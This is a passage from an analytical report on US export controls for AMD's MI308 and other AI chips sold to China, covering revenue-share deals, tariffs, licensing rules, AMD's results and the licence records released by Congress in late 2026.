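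Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security saw "a very good chance" that courts would strike the arrangement down. Courts can do so only if someone with the right to sue brings a case, and the companies have little reason to, because a company that won could lose its licences. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about the 25% terms, and it applies equally here. AMD nonetheless warned investors that a government request for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

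### The security objections

Members of both parties also criticized the deal as policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that the government should ban the sales if they were dangerous rather than make money from them. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that the deal would set a precedent encouraging officials to license technology useful to Chinese AI. Harrell similarly argued that agencies that want the revenue have a reason to approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

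The July reversal also concerned some former officials, according to the Congressional Research Service. They told reporters that the United States had bargained over export controls in trade talks, which it had traditionally refused to do. China could reasonably conclude that other controls were negotiable too.

Trump replied that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had an equivalent under another name. "Obsolete" is a fair description of the chip's compute but not of its memory. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and so does the MI308 if AMD didn't cut its memory. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the government's decision four months earlier to restrict both chips, apparently because of their bandwidth. And it doesn't address the objection about incentives, which would hold even if both chips were harmless.

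The companies had a stronger argument for allowing the sales. NVIDIA told Export Compliance Daily that American AI technology could become the world standard if the United States competed, and compared the alternative to losing the country's lead in 5G. AMD argues in its filings that the controls make it easier for Chinese rivals to develop and sell their own chips. If so, a ban has a security drawback of its own. But someone could accept this argument in full and still think the government shouldn't take a share of the revenue.

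### Whether AMD paid

AMD must have owed nothing under the 15% deal for the third quarter of 2025, because it recorded no MI308 revenue from customers in China in the three months to 27 September, although it had licences for some Chinese customers by the time it reported its results. Su's remark in December was still conditional on AMD shipping the chips. There seems to be no public record of AMD paying the 15% on any later sale, or of how the government would have collected it.

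## Sales and new rules from late 2025 to late 2026

AMD sold no MI308s to China in the third quarter of 2025. In November, AMD (2025) forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $9.6 billion, plus or minus $300 million, excluding any MI308 sales to China. In February, AMD (2026) reported actual revenue of $10.27 billion, including about $390 million from MI308 sales to China. Without those sales, revenue would have been about $9.88 billion, still near the top of the forecast range.

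The $390 million was about 7% of AMD's data-centre revenue for the quarter and about a quarter of the $1.5 billion in sales that AMD had expected to lose in 2025 because of the licence requirement.

AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026. In May, AMD (2026) reported total revenue of $10.25 billion for the quarter but gave no figure for the MI308. Its August results announcement mentioned the chip only to explain the charge AMD had taken a year earlier. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports record data-centre revenue for the third quarter and attributes the growth to server processors and AMD's AI accelerators in general.

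| Quarter | MI308 sales to China | AMD's data-centre revenue | Status of the MI308 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | None | $4.3 billion | AMD's result |
| Fourth, 2025 | About $390 million | $5.4 billion | AMD's result |
| First, 2026 | About $100 million | $5.8 billion | AMD's forecast, with no result in its announcement |
| Second, 2026 | Unknown | $6.7 billion | No figure in AMD's announcement |
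| Third, 2026 | Unknown | $8.5 billion | No known figure |

MI308 sales after March 2026 were probably small. AMD had included the chip in its two previous forecasts, even when it expected no sales, and then stopped mentioning it. This is weak evidence, because the rest of the business had grown so much that AMD might not have thought small sales worth listing. Another $100 million would have been only about 1% of data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

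### The $360 million release

AMD's fourth-quarter results also included a gain of about $360 million from MI308 inventory and related commitments that it had written down earlier in the year. This reduced the original $800 million charge to a net charge of about $440 million for 2025.

AMD may still recover the remaining $440 million. US accounting rules generally don't allow a company to raise the value of written-down inventory just because its sales prospects have improved, so any benefit will appear when AMD sells more of these chips.

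AMD also calculated that the release and the MI308 sales together added $430 million to its gross profit, a rare indication of how profitable the chip is. The $390 million in sales and the $360 million release total $750 million, so costs must have been about $320 million. That is 82% of the MI308's revenue and leaves a gross margin of about 18%, compared with about 55% for the rest of AMD's business.

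The government's 15% share of the $390 million, about $58 million, could explain some of the gap. If AMD paid that amount and counted it as a cost of sales, the chips themselves cost about $260 million, and their margin before the payment was about a third. AMD hasn't published a breakdown, and it may also have cut its prices to clear old stock. In any case, the MI308 seems to have been much less profitable than AMD's other products.

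### Washington turns to stronger chips

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell a much faster chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received 25%. He said the same approach would apply to AMD.

The H200 has the same compute as the H100, but with 141 GB of memory at 4.8 TB/s. AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, has the same compute as the MI300X, with 256 GB of memory at 6 TB/s.

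The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into force on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews some applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip can qualify if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples.

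Even the full MI300X is within these limits, which are much looser than the 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth that reportedly triggered a licence requirement the previous April.

The rule has many other conditions. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay orders from US customers or divert manufacturing capacity from those customers' chips. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

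The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and they must enter the United States for testing before going to China. In January the government imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for uses such as US data centres. The tariff covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 or 20,800 to 21,100. The H200 (about 15,800) is in the first range and the MI325X (about 20,900) is in the second.

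A tariff on imports is easier to defend than a 15% share of export revenue, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in practice, since the chips enter the country only because the export rule requires it.

### How the new terms apply to the MI308

| | MI308 | MI325X | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak compute | Below 300 TFLOPS (inferred) | 1,307 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
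| TPP | Below 4,800 (inferred) | About 20,900 | About 15,800 |
| Memory | 192 GB (reported) | 256 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s, if uncut (inferred) | 6 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Within the January performance limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On sale in the United States | No known sales | Yes | Yes |
| In a TPP band of the 25% tariff | No | Yes | Yes |

The MI308 easily meets the performance limits but almost certainly fails the condition on US sales. The rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and the MI308 has no known US sales.

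The 50% cap leads to the same result. If AMD has shipped no MI308s to US customers, it can export none. To export 10,000 under the new policy, it would first have to sell 20,000 in the United States, where buyers have no obvious reason to want them.

The MI325X oddly has an easier route to China than a chip with less than a quarter of its compute. But the condition fits one of the bureau's stated aims, protecting the supply of chips to American customers. It also removes the incentive to design a new chip just below each export limit, as AMD did with the MI308.

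Failing this condition did not end MI308 sales. AMD already had some licences by November 2025, and the January rule does not cancel them. AMD forecast $100 million in MI308 sales less than three weeks after the rule took effect, so it evidently expected to keep shipping.

New licences are harder to predict because the rules that apply depend on specifications AMD hasn't released. The January rule covers chips in the published export-control category, but the government imposed the MI308's licence requirement by letter. If the MI308 is fast enough to need advance notification under the 2023 thresholds, it also belongs to that category, and a new application would face a presumption of denial. If it is below those thresholds, only the letter applies, and the government doesn't seem to have published a policy for reviewing such applications.

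The 25% tariff doesn't cover the MI308 either, because even the lower band starts at almost three times the chip's maximum TPP. The only known revenue share for the MI308 is therefore the 15% that officials told AMD they expected.

### Demand for the weaker chip

A Chinese company that could buy either the MI308 or the MI325X would usually prefer the MI325X. The MI325X has the same compute as the MI300X, so it has the same advantage over the MI308 in processing prompts. For training, it would take four to nine MI308s to match the peak compute of one MI325X.

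The difference is much smaller when the chips write an answer for one user. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, each token takes at least 13 milliseconds on an MI308 if its memory has not been cut down, 12 on an MI325X and 15 on an H200. An operator who used other chips to process prompts might therefore still want MI308s if they were cheap enough. They would offer more memory bandwidth per dollar than the MI325X if they cost less than about 88% as much, before counting the extra power and equipment.

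The approval of the MI325X should sharply reduce demand for the MI308, but only if Chinese companies can get the stronger chip. Congress released records in November 2026 that help show whether they could.

### The licence records of November 2026

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that NVIDIA and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, gives the exact numbers as 3,444,160 and 879,868 and places the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

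EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the approvals by buyer:

| Buyer | NVIDIA chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
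| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers or approvals. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials capped how many chips each supplier could sell to one customer.

Some news reports gave a much lower total. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a total of 272,000, but this covers only Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. It matches the figures for those four companies in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). ServerNews also puts overall approvals at 800,000, apparently a loose rounding of the committee's number.

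ServerNews reports that the government approved Tencent's requests in full, at 150,000 chips. That is hard to reconcile with J News Network's report that NVIDIA applied in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s under a single application. NVIDIA may have later reduced or withdrawn that application.

The 879,868 chips probably don't include the MI308. J News Network says the licences cover the H200 and MI325X, and none of these reports mentions the MI308. AMD also obtained at least some of its MI308 licences before December 2025, when the records begin.

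### From approvals to deliveries

The bureau's tables date from 11 May 2026 and carry the status "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that China received 879,868 chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to J News Network.

ServerNews reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in its most recent quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, before it stopped shipments altogether. It is unclear how many MI325Xs AMD delivered, if any. AMD didn't mention sales of that chip to China in its results announcements for the first two quarters of 2026.

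The 50% cap may have kept AMD from shipping all the chips it had approval to sell. EconoTimes lists approvals for 300,000 AMD chips. To ship them all, AMD would need to have sold at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, but assuming a price of $10,000 each, those sales would total $6 billion, more than a third of its data-centre revenue in 2025.

The MI325X can't replace the MI308 if approved chips never arrive. But if the stronger MI325X was scarce and the MI308 was still available, AMD would probably have sold more MI308s in 2026, and there is no sign that it did. Either AMD had few usable licences for the MI308 or Chinese companies no longer wanted many MI308s.

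### Chinese buyers

It isn't publicly known who bought the $390 million of MI308s. The best lead is TechNode's 2025 report that Alibaba planned to order more than 40,000. At about $9,750 each, 40,000 chips would total $390 million, but the real price is unknown, and Alibaba doesn't seem to have confirmed the purchase.

Chinese companies requested 3.4 million stronger American chips. Alibaba alone sought 950,000 H200s and MI325Xs, according to ServerNews, and received approval for 75,000. Companies may have requested more than they intended to buy, since applications cost far less than chips, but the total still suggests that many would have bought American hardware if both governments had let them.

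Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid NVIDIA's H20, especially for government work. The H20 is the MI308's closest competitor, so the same concerns could easily have discouraged MI308 orders, although AMD still made its $390 million of sales a few months later.

By late 2026, ServerNews described the Chinese market as practically closed to AMD and Nvidia. AMD had begun looking for other business there. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reported in September that AMD was concentrating on AI-capable PCs, AI hardware outside data centres, and partnerships with developers and universities.

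In November the United States also tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. That could make chips inside China more valuable, including any MI308s AMD can still deliver, but Chinese chipmakers may gain more than AMD.
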